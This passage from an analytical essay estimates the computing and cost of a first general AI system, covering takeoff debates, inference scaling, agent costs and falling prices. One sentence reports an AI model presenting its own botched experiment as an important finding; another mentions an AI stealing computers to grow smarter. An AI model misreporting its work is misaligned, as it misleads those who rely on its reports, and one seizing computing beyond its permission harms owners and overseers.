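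Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reported that Aschenbrenner expected the large technology companies to invest "many hundreds of billions" of dollars each in AI. Shulman explained that they might do so because a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars would pay for itself within weeks if it could do work worth $100 an hour. At the H100's 2025 price of $26,000, that would take 260 hours, or 11 days of continuous work, before electricity and other expenses.

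The calculation assumes that one chip can do one person's work. A copy that needs 50 chips takes about a year and a half to earn back their price, and one that needs 3,300 takes about a century. The prospect of huge profits therefore does little to shorten the price delay, since those profits appear only once a copy is nearly cheap enough. Investors may still pay in advance if they expect costs to fall, as they already do for AI. A system that does something no person can might also earn far more than $100 an hour.

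Spending does more to shorten the numbers delay, because it adds chips. It can also lower their price a little. Shulman thought that if chip designs stopped improving, manufacturers could spread the cost of each design over much longer production runs, and buyers might pay perhaps a tenth as much for the hardware. The chips would still use as much electricity, so total running costs would fall by less than the hardware price.

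An expensive start also weakens the research feedback. Suppose a copy costs $10,000 an hour and its owners control a tenth of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. They could run about 480 copies, which, running nonstop, would work as many hours as about 2,000 people. That is several times the few hundred researchers Aschenbrenner counted at a leading lab, but far short of 100 million, and running the copies would leave no chips for experiments. If costs then fell at Aschenbrenner's ordinary trend rate, the same chips could run 1,500 copies after a year and 4,800 after two. The feedback would still build, but from a much lower base than either he or Shulman had in mind.

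### Idle hardware and a missing idea

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute does not think the first general AI has to be expensive. If the missing piece is an idea, whoever finds it can use the surplus computing power that has built up in the meantime.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky explained why such a system might not have to wait for chip factories. He compared it to the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the last, and the total doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If the neutrons that came out immediately had multiplied by 1.0006 on their own, the total would have doubled every tenth of a second.

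An AI could use its intelligence to gain more intelligence slowly, by building new chip factories, or quickly, by rewriting software and renting (or stealing) existing computers. Yudkowsky thought an AI could become much more intelligent through the fast methods alone.

Yudkowsky's evidence came from human evolution. Brains grew only about fourfold over five million years, while ability grew enormously. The mathematician John von Neumann did far more than twice the scientific work of an average person, but his brain was not twice the size. Yudkowsky concluded that large gains in intelligence had not needed exponentially more computing. He also thought it pointless to forecast AI from Moore's law, because the amount of computing that general AI needs depends on the software.

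The evidence supports the claim that a good design can get much better without much more hardware. It doesn't show how much hardware the first working design will need, and Yudkowsky admitted that he knew relatively little about the returns to size. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) reproduces a discussion in which he made much bolder claims. He said a superintelligence could probably fit a human-level mind on a 286, a computer chip from 1982, and that people might eventually manage it on a home computer from 1995. Byrnes knew of no written argument for either claim.

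Critics of the overhang argument reply that a slightly worse system would come first and use the same idle hardware, so no single system would cause a sudden jump. This reply works if progress consists of many small improvements. But if a single essential idea is missing, every earlier system lacks it, and the hardware stays unused for general AI.

### General AI on a gaming PC

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies AI safety at the Astera Institute, gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC of January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, would be enough to run a human-level system at human speed. By "human-level" he meant able to do science as well as John von Neumann. He gave an 85% chance that a gaming PC sold in 2033 could run such a system at a fifth of human speed or faster.

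Both probabilities apply three years after it becomes widely known how to build such a system, so they allow for a short delay. But Byrnes doubted that the first one would need one of the world's largest computers, since people try out many more ideas on small machines than on giant ones. If he is right, there would be almost no wait for the system to become cheap. He pointed out that even if his hardware estimate was ten times too low, eight of Nvidia's A100 chips would be enough, and those already rented for less than $10 an hour. There would also be no wait to run many copies, because the AI chips in use at the end of 2025 could do enough arithmetic for about 300 million.

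Byrnes's main argument is that the calculations that make people intelligent already fit inside a brain, so a programmer who understood them could run them with no more computing than a brain uses. He expected to need much less, because simulating neurons would be like simulating a calculator. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, and it takes vastly longer to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. He later added a real example: a perfectly faithful copy of a 1990 Nintendo console needed a 3-gigahertz PC, though 25-megahertz PCs had run good-enough versions in the 1990s.

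Byrnes had discussed training in an earlier post, *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021). At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years:

**10¹⁵ operations a second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations**

That much computing cost about $10 million in 2019, and Grok 4's training run used 500 times as much. Byrnes thought it plausible, meaning more than 25% likely, that developers who understood the brain's learning method could train a general system for less than $10 million. He thought they might need up to ten years to turn the idea into well-tested, widely used systems. Deep learning had taken about seven years to go from its 2012 breakthrough to billion-parameter models, and he guessed that a successor that could reuse much of the same equipment and expertise would take three to six years.

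By 2025 he expected things to move faster. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guessed that one gaming graphics card might be enough to train such an AI as well as run it. He estimated that a new kind of AI would go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in zero to two years, with at most about 30 person-years of research in between. He argued that a slow transition would require an obstacle that lets AI become impressive but then holds it back for years, and he couldn't think of one. The design he had in mind would already be good at learning anything, and its developers could make it larger and faster or copy it. He thought such AI was probably 5 to 25 years away.

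### How to count a brain's operations

Like AI Impacts, Byrnes multiplied the number of synapses by how often each one carries a signal. He then multiplied by the calculations needed to reproduce the effect of one signal. He started from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and chose values near the bottom of Carlsmith's ranges. Other people in the discussion under his post made different choices. Converted at 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and $3 an hour for an H100, their totals give very different prices:

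| Estimate | Synapses | Signals or updates a second | Operations each | Total a second | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 10¹⁴ | Up to 1 | 1 | Up to 10¹⁴ | Up to $0.15 |
| Carlsmith's range | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 100 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | $0.02 to $150 |
| A commenter | 7 × 10¹³ | 1,000 | 1 | 7 × 10¹⁶ | About $100 |
| Jacob Cannell | 10¹⁵, mostly empty | 100 | 1 | 10¹⁷ | $150 |

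The commenter and Byrnes disagree least about the number of synapses. Neurons signal rarely, about once every one to ten seconds on average, but someone simulating them on a computer may have to update every synapse many times a second in case a signal arrives. That is almost entirely why the commenter's total is higher than Byrnes's.

Cannell agreed that 10¹⁴ signals a second was a reasonable figure for the brain. But graphics chips reach their rated speed only when they multiply dense blocks of numbers, and most possible connections in the brain don't exist. Most of the chip's operations would therefore be multiplications by zero, which raises the requirement to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

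The number of operations per signal depends on what a neuron does. Byrnes thought much of a neuron's work amounted to simple logic, so one operation was enough. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied a similar starting figure by 100,000 to account for the calculations inside each cell. Neuroscientists don't know which of those details intelligence needs, so counting synapses more accurately won't resolve the question.

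Byrnes also had to show that a gaming card has enough memory. He estimated that an adult brain holds at most about 10 gigabytes of useful information, although it has 100 trillion synapses. The RTX 4090 can read 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read all of that information 100 times a second.

In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The card has only 24 gigabytes of memory, and even a card that could hold 100 gigabytes could read all of it only ten times a second. Byrnes did not change his probabilities, because he had allowed for errors of that size and expected future researchers to find ways around the shortage.

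### One copy or a thousand

Cannell, who disputes an AI takeoff within days or hours in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, thought the main flaw in Byrnes's estimate was its treatment of memory. A graphics chip can do about 1,000 calculations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory, so it has to use each fetched number about 1,000 times to stay busy. One mind thinking one thought at a time uses the number for each connection about once per step, which leaves the chip waiting nearly all the time. Running a thousand copies of the same mind together keeps the chip busy because they can all use each number as it arrives.

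In his comments on Byrnes's post, Cannell calculated that a single brain-sized network would need about 100 RTX 4090s just to move its data fast enough. Elsewhere he has argued that a network as large as the brain needs about 1,000 graphics chips to hold it, and that the same chips can run about 1,000 copies, so running one copy costs nearly as much as running 1,000.

At $3 a chip-hour, 1,000 chips cost $3,000 an hour. A buyer who needed only one copy would pay the full $3,000, but a company with work for 1,000 copies would pay $3 an hour for each. Cannell's argument rules out a general system on a home computer. It also undermines the case for a long delay, which assumes that a single copy would fill an enormous machine, because a machine that could run one copy could usually run many. If the argument is right, the numbers delay would be short and the price delay would depend on how much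 work the buyer had.

Speed would be harder to get. Cannell argued that a million graphics chips would run a million copies at roughly the speed of a brain, rather than a thousand copies a thousand times faster. He thought that getting both size and speed would require chips that store information where they process it, as synapses do. Aschenbrenner assumed that owners could run fewer copies at up to 100 times human speed. Anthropic's fast mode shows that some such trade is possible today, but it speeds up a model by a factor of only 2.5.

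Byrnes answered that a computer doesn't need to store one number per synapse, because the brain holds far less information than it has connections. Cannell thought this saved memory only by adding calculations, since a compact network has to use all its numbers for every thought, while the brain activates only a few of its connections. Byrnes estimated that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, used about a tenth as much arithmetic as the brain for a comparable bit of thinking. Cannell estimated that the two used roughly the same amount. Byrnes lowered his probabilities slightly after Cannell commented on a draft. Neither could test the main assumption, since nobody has built a network that does what a whole brain does.

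### The systems that exist came from scaling

The history of AI is some evidence against a cheap first system. Developers got from early chatbots to today's agents largely by using more computing, and no small program has come close to matching those agents. In a 2020 report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra gave only 5% weight to the idea that a human lifetime's worth of computing would be enough for training. If it were enough, she argued, several companies could already have afforded it, yet none had produced general AI. Byrnes replied that companies can't use a method nobody has discovered, and that the brain shows such a method exists.

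Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus also expected human-level AI to need more computing power than Byrnes did. When he wrote in 2023, their median forecast was that it would need 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second five years after it was first demonstrated. That is 3,000 times his figure and would cost about $450 an hour on H100s. Byrnes suggested that the forecasters might be imagining a much larger version of existing language models, and that such a model could pass Metaculus's test without being able to do science like von Neumann.

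His position therefore depends on language models falling short. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), he conceded that their abilities would have surprised him if he had been made to guess earlier. He still believed they could not keep inventing concepts and building on them for years, as people do, because they don't keep updating what they know. In *Foom & Doom 1* he had also predicted that language models would be only ordinary research tools in the search for the next kind of AI.

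If scaling produces the first general system, the brain is a poor guide to its starting price. Byrnes said he was most likely to be wrong if researchers missed an important principle and made up for it with brute force. In that case, the brain would indicate how far the price could eventually fall. A system that starts at $10,000 an hour could become more than 60,000 times cheaper if Byrnes's count is right. If it has to match Cannell's count, it could become only about 67 times cheaper, just enough to reach $150 an hour.

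### Where the views part

The disagreement with the case for a long delay comes down to a few factual questions:

- **How much of its owners' computing does one copy use?** A long delay requires a large share. Aschenbrenner and Shulman expect a tiny one, and Byrnes expects a single graphics card to be enough.
- **Does the first general system come from scaling present methods or from a new idea?** Scaling makes an expensive start more likely, while a new idea could leave most existing hardware idle until someone finds it.
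- **How fast do better methods cut running costs when the hardware stays the same?** Most estimates of a decade or more assume little or no improvement.
- **How much can extra AI researchers achieve without extra computing for experiments?** Aschenbrenner's tenfold speed-up depends on this, and so do Shulman's shrinking doubling times.
- **Can owners use more chips to make one copy think faster, or only to run more copies?** If Cannell is right, copies could be cheap and plentiful years before any of them thinks 100 times as fast as a person.

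## How much computing a first general system needs to train and to run

If the first general system is built like today's models, training it will take so much more computing than running it that one copy would use only a tiny part of its owners' hardware. The system could still be expensive to run if it had to do an enormous amount of thinking for every job, which is how developers have been getting their best results since 2024.

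### From one training run to half a million copies

Take a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, twice Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, that lasts 100 days. The machine has to average

**10²⁷ FLOP ÷ 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.16 × 10²⁰ FLOP a second**

Suppose the finished model uses 10¹² parameters for each token it writes. These are its *active* parameters, since many models leave most of the others idle at any moment. Each one takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a token costs 2 × 10¹² FLOP. A copy that writes 100 tokens a second uses 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, and the machine that trained the model could in principle run

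**1.16 × 10²⁰ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 580,000 copies**

If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, as Aschenbrenner assumed, each copy would think 60 times as fast. Some current models are slower than the example. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 tokens a second for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in 2026. At that speed, the machine could run about twice as many copies with the same total output.

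The number is so large because the training data contain so much text. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as writing one, because the machine also has to work out how to adjust every parameter. A machine that can train on a body of text in 100 days can therefore write three times as much text in the next 100 days. In the example, the training data come to about 170 trillion tokens, so a single copy would have to write 58 million tokens a second to use the machine's full capacity.

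Larger training runs tend to raise the number of copies of a model that the training chips can run. In 2023 Davidson estimated that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 on the chips that trained it, each writing ten words a second, and he expected the number to grow tenfold with each new generation. Training a model ten times as large on ten times as much data takes 100 times as much computing, but running each copy takes only ten times as much.

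Memory is a limit as well as arithmetic. If the chips average 40% of their rated speed, the machine contains about 145,000 H100s. Each has 80 gigabytes of memory, or 20 gigabytes per copy, and a copy needs memory for everything it has read so far. Designs vary a lot, but at 100 kilobytes per token, a 10,000-token document takes up one gigabyte. Claude Opus 5 accepts up to a million tokens, which would take up 100 gigabytes at that rate, more than a whole chip can hold.

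Moving that data is harder than storing it. To write each new token, the chips normally have to fetch the stored record of all earlier tokens. If a copy has a 100-gigabyte record and writes 100 tokens a second, it needs 10,000 gigabytes a second, about as much as three H100s can deliver. The machine could run only about 48,000 such copies, a twelfth of the original figure. Cannell's remedy of running many copies together works for the model's parameters, which all copies share, but not for these records, because each copy has its own. Developers can compress the records or skip parts of them, so the true number of copies is probably between 48,000 and the original figure.

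A buyer who wants only a few copies doesn't need a supercomputer. At one byte per parameter, 10¹² parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes, which fits in two servers with eight H100s each. The two servers cost $48 an hour to rent at $3 a chip-hour, and have about one nine-thousandth as many chips as were used to train the model. A model with many idle parameters needs several times as many servers, because idle parameters also take up memory.

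### Who can pay for the training run

At the H100's 2025 price, 145,000 chips cost about $3.8 billion, not counting buildings, networking and power. Renting them for 100 days at $3 a chip-hour would cost about $1 billion. On the same assumptions, Grok 4's training run would have cost about $500 million. These figures cover only the final run. Laboratories also pay for staff, data and many experiments.

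Many large companies and most rich governments could afford a $1 billion training run. A run 100 times as large would cost about $100 billion at the same prices, which very few of them could afford.

The hardware is less scarce than the early writers expected. Epoch AI counted enough AI computing worldwide at the end of 2025 for 110 machines like the one in the example, each using about 0.9% of the total. Loosemore and Goertzel's guess of hundreds of top-class supercomputers was roughly right, but if each machine can run 580,000 copies of the system, 110 machines can run 64 million.

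A developer could run a new system without stopping all its other work. Epoch AI has argued that a developer does best by splitting its computing about evenly between training models and running them. With that split, the chips already serving customers can switch to a new model when it is finished.

### Thinking longer about every problem

Until 2024, developers improved their models mainly by training larger ones on more data. The computing used for this training grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024, according to Epoch AI figures cited in Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. OpenAI's o1 then showed that a model could also do much better by writing out a long chain of reasoning before answering. This approach, called *inference scaling*, raises the running cost of every task, so it would make the cheap copies in the example more expensive to run.

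The most extreme early case was o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports its results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find fairly easy. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored 5%. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tried o3 on 100 puzzles at two settings:

| Setting | Attempts per puzzle | Tokens per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle (2025 estimate) |
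|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower computing | 6 | 335,000 | 75.7% | $26 |
| Higher computing | 1,024 | 57 million | 87.5% | $4,560 |

ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. At its higher setting, o3 used 172 times as much computing as at its lower one, and the share of puzzles it got wrong fell by roughly half.

The costs in the table differ from those given at launch. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* recorded that the lower setting originally cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. OpenAI gave no price for the higher setting, but it used 172 times as much computing, which at the same rate comes to about $2,900 a puzzle. A few months later, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task* reported a far higher estimate for the same amount of computing. OpenAI hadn't set a price for this version of o3, so ARC Prize used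 the prices of other OpenAI models, and the estimate depended on which model it chose. Even the lowest estimate, $2,900, is nearly 600 times what a person cost, although ARC Prize expected the cost to fall quickly.

Ord, quoted in Tom's Guide, calculated that o3 wrote about 43 million words per puzzle, roughly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The machine in the example could write that much in about one second. Since o3 took nearly 14 minutes per puzzle, the machine could work on about 840 puzzles at once at that pace, instead of running 580,000 ordinary copies.

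A first general system could plausibly be expensive to run because its developer used more computing per task in place of more training. Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times as much computing per task improves a model about as much as five times as much computing in training. By that rule, a developer that couldn't afford to train a model with 100 times as much computing could get the same ability from its present model by using about 720 times as much computing on every task.

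At Claude Fable 5.2's price, a copy that generates 100 tokens a second costs $14.40 an hour, not counting input tokens. 720 times as much would be about $10,000 an hour. The research behind Ord's rule is imprecise, so the multiple could be anywhere from 100 to 10,000, which gives $1,400 to $144,000 an hour.

By the same reasoning, that price could fall once the developer could afford the larger training run, because it would no longer need the extra thinking. If the new model were ten times as large, it would cost about ten times as much per token, or $144 an hour, slightly less than METR's figure for a person. Training runs would become 100 times as large in just under three years at the old growth rate of fivefold a year. But Ord thought that growth had already slowed by early 2025, and someone would have to pay $100 billion for the run.

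It isn't clear that a model can make good use of 720 times as much thinking. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, where Yudkowsky works, points out that returns diminish and performance levels off beyond a certain number of tokens. Ord agrees that many current techniques reach a plateau, but thinks laboratories are quickly learning to push it back. He notes that o3 made use of 10,000 times as much computing as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. Longer thinking helps most when the answer can be checked, as in mathematics and programming, or when the task also takes people a long time. If it doesn't help enough with other intellectual work, developers will have to reach general ability through better training, and the first general system is more likely to be cheap to run.

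Developers can also train a model to do with little computing what previously took a lot. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that taught itself the board game Go. It started with a model that could suggest a move without searching ahead. The program used that model to guide a search through thousands of possible continuations, which produced better moves but took much more computing. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the results of the search, so that it could suggest better moves without searching, and repeated the cycle with the improved model. Most of the computing for the search was therefore done once, during training, instead of every time the program played. The method needs a reliable way to tell good results from bad ones, which exists for Go and for many problems in mathematics and programming but is much harder to find for tasks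 like giving legal advice or choosing a research topic.

### What an hour of an agent's work costs

In December 2025, Ord estimated what AI agents cost for each hour of human work they replace. He used a METR chart that shows how long a software task each agent could complete at different budgets. At their most economical, Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour and o3 cost $40. Costs rose steeply as the agents neared the longest tasks they could complete. Grok 4 reached $13 an hour, GPT-5 reached $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350, nearly three times the hourly cost Ord assumed for a human engineer.

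Ord saw moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising as agents took on longer tasks. If that continued, agents would be impractically expensive when they first reached a new level of ability, and users would have to wait for prices to fall. He also warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates based on o1 and might be several times too high.

Ord's method probably overstates the hourly cost for another reason. He divides the budget by a task length, but METR's chart shows the budget allowed for each task, which has to be large enough for the most expensive tasks that count towards an agent's score. Many of those take people much longer than the length he uses.

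METR's published data on individual runs show much lower costs. GPT-5 typically cost about $1.29 when it succeeded at a task that takes a person one to two hours. Across leading models, a successful run near the limit of the model's ability costs roughly 3% of what a person would, and that share has not risen as the models have improved. The models may have succeeded on the cheaper tasks, so 3% is probably too low for a full workload. Still, these data are better evidence than Ord's of what agents cost on work they can do, and they don't support the idea that each new level of ability starts out more expensive than people.

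Agents can now work for days, but the cost of a run depends more on the number of agents than on its length. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. One agent writing 100 tokens a second for 30 hours would produce 10.8 million tokens, at a cost of about $430. A thousand agents running for the same time would cost about $430,000.

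*Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) describes a research system from the company PSI that ran on an unreleased Anthropic model and proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by its third day. At Fable 5.2's price, three days of continuous writing would cost about $1,000 per agent. But the unreleased model has no public price and could cost its developer far more to run. If an expensive general system appears first inside a laboratory, outsiders will have trouble telling how expensive it is.

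Better models don't always need more tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

### Are today's models the first general system?

Some people think general AI has already arrived. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman had said so at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, is a little more cautious in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026). He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

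Two tests of real work give a better idea of how far behind it is. One, the Remote Labor Index, tests AI agents on 240 whole freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects were worth more than $144,000 in total, or about $600 each, and took professionals a median of 11.5 hours, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent did at least as well.

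When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 15.8%, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thought this gain alone showed that the model could handle work that AI previously could not do.

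The index also shows why success rates can matter more than prices. The Center for AI Safety gave Fable 5 up to 24 hours and $150 for each project, and that budget was about a quarter of what the average professional charged. A second agent criticised each piece of work, and the first revised it until the second accepted it or the money ran out. If every attempt used the full $150, a client who also paid for failures would have spent about $950 per acceptable project at a success rate of 15.8%, more than a person would charge. With the same budget and a success rate of 41.3%, the client would have spent about $360.

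The client would also have to find out which projects had failed, and AI can't yet do that reliably. An automated judge tried by the Center for AI Safety passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as the human evaluators did.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI does regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the work against the requirements an employee would have to meet. In October the two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected all of the work or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

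*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) repeated the test in November with newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

Fable 5.2's two scores measure different things, so the higher one doesn't mean better results. Its 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index means it fully succeeded at about two projects in five. Its 82% on Epoch AI's tasks means its work met most of the requirements, but none of it was good enough to accept as it was.

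Freelance projects also come with a written brief and all the necessary files, while an employee has to know what the organisation wants and judge which results matter. Epoch AI's test is also harder because it drops tasks once AI can do them, so it will always make AI look some way short of a human employee. In October, Hong and her colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work.

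On this evidence, no public model matches skilled people across most intellectual work, so none is a first general system in the sense used here. They also aren't expensive compared with human labor. An hour of continuous writing by Fable 5.2 costs about a tenth as much as an hour of a skilled engineer's time, not counting the cost of reading.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already not worth paying for on many tasks. This is often because a cheaper model is good enough. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic itself recommends Opus 5.5 for most work.

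These models mostly lack reliability and judgement. If better training supplies both while prices stay close to today's, the first general system will cost less than a skilled person from the start. It would start at $10,000 an hour only if developers had to make up for the missing reliability and judgement by spending hundreds of times as much on every task.

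## How fast the cost of a given ability falls

If the first general system is expensive, how long it takes to become cheap depends mainly on how fast its running cost falls. Since 2023, the computing that a dollar spent on AI chips buys has grown about 1.5 times each year. The price of reaching a given score on an AI test has fallen much faster, by roughly five to ten times a year, because developers also keep reducing the computing needed. A thousandfold fall takes 17 years at the first rate and three or four at the second.

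### Chips, memory and power

Epoch AI calculated its figure of 49% a year by adding up the rated performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 and dividing by the money spent on them, adjusted for inflation. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66% a year, so better hardware alone would cut costs a thousandfold in about 14 to 22 years.

A comparison over a longer period gives the same rate. Nvidia's GB300, first delivered in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as powerful. A dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much performance, an increase of 49% a year over nine years.

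Owners must move to newer chips to get most of this gain. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and still cost $26,000 in 2025. A general AI system that stayed on its original hardware would get cheaper mainly through better software.

Rated performance is also an imperfect guide to what a chip can do, because real jobs depend on memory, networking and software. The capacity to run AI agents has lately grown faster than the ratings suggest. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing could do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

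Prices depend on supply and demand as well as engineering. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* noted that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year, while the computing power of new chips sold is growing only 2.5-fold. But Nvidia's rivals are expanding. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026.

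More competition could lower chip prices even without better engineering. Google gets about 2.5 times as much rated performance per dollar from its TPU v6e as buyers get from Nvidia's GB300, partly because Google pays close to what its chips cost to make, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin.

Memory could instead raise costs. Tech Jacks Solutions, in a summary of Epoch AI's work from May 2026, names high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, as a driver of chip prices. Expensive memory would raise the cost of long-running agents most, since each copy has to store a record of everything it has read.

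Electricity is still a small part of the cost. By Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figures, an H100 uses about 10 cents of electricity an hour, compared with about $3 in rent, so doubling the price of power would raise the total by only 3%. But even free chips would need electricity, so cheaper chips alone could cut the cost only about 30-fold. For hardware to cut it a thousandfold, chips must also use far less energy per calculation.

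### How much comes from better methods

Most estimates of progress in methods are about training. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. That means it halved about every eight months, the figure Shulman used in his argument for a fast transition.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had produced the gain. They replaced the improvements in a small modern language model with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more computing the model then needed to reach the same standard. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. Together they saved a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the individual savings, because their effects overlapped. Adding published estimates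 for inventions they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in large models. Gundlach and colleagues trained networks of various sizes using the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, which the transformer replaced after 2017. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computing than the LSTM to reach an easy standard and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023 gave a factor of 352.

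Developers gained another factor of 3.7 by learning to balance model size against the amount of training data, and this gain too appears mainly at large scale. All the changes together gave a factor of 3,360, or about 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

The exact figures are uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the result for 2023 is a long extrapolation, and a small error in the trend would change it a lot. The study also ends before reasoning models appeared.

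Still, the finding matters for the price delay, because making a general system cheap means getting the same ability with less computing. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that for training runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, methods may have improved just 20-fold in about a decade, which is slower than Moore's law. If training runs stopped growing, progress in methods might slow too.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests another explanation. Developers may have found methods that suit large models because they were building ever larger models and looking for ways to do so. With a fixed amount of computing power, they might have looked for and found different methods.

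The NanoGPT speedrun gives this explanation some support. It achieved a 31-fold speedup in 22 months, or more than sixfold a year, though on a very small model and not entirely by reducing the number of calculations. The starting point probably also left more room for improvement than a leading laboratory's model would. But the participants found large savings at a small scale once they set out to find them, and the owners of an expensive general system would have the same aim and much more money.

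More efficient training lowers running costs by a smaller factor than the efficiency gain, because the cost per token is roughly proportional to the square root of training compute. A 2.1-fold annual gain in training efficiency therefore lowers running costs only about 1.45-fold.

Developers can cut running costs more directly by training a small model to imitate a large one's answers (*distillation*), storing each parameter in fewer bits, or training the model to reason more briefly. Studies of prices capture the combined effect.

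### What buyers pay for the same score

In March 2025 Epoch AI published a study of what it cost to match well-known models' scores on six tests. For each score, Epoch tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that did at least as well. Matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024. The fitted trend for that score fell 40-fold per year. Across all the scores, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, with a median of 50-fold.

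These rates are probably too high to apply to a general system. The study left out reasoning models, which write far more tokens per question. Epoch AI also found that the steepest declines came only after January 2024, and it wasn't sure they would last.

By February 2026, Epoch AI's own estimate was much lower. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* called the earlier study less than ideal evidence and put the fall at "very roughly" five- to tenfold a year. It replied to Ord, who had argued that long reasoning is a lasting burden because users pay for it every time. Epoch AI agreed that the first users would pay a lot but expected the price of any given ability to drop quickly. At tenfold a year, the fastest rate in its range, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

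The article gives an example from FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of roughly fivefold a year.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, counted tokens in the same way on a larger scale. They multiplied the prices charged between April 2024 and November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on a whole test. They then estimated how fast the price of a fixed score had fallen among the best-value models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. To separate technical progress from shrinking profit margins, they repeated the estimate with *open-weight* models, which anyone can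 download and run, so that sellers have little room for a markup. Finally, they divided out the gains from cheaper hardware:

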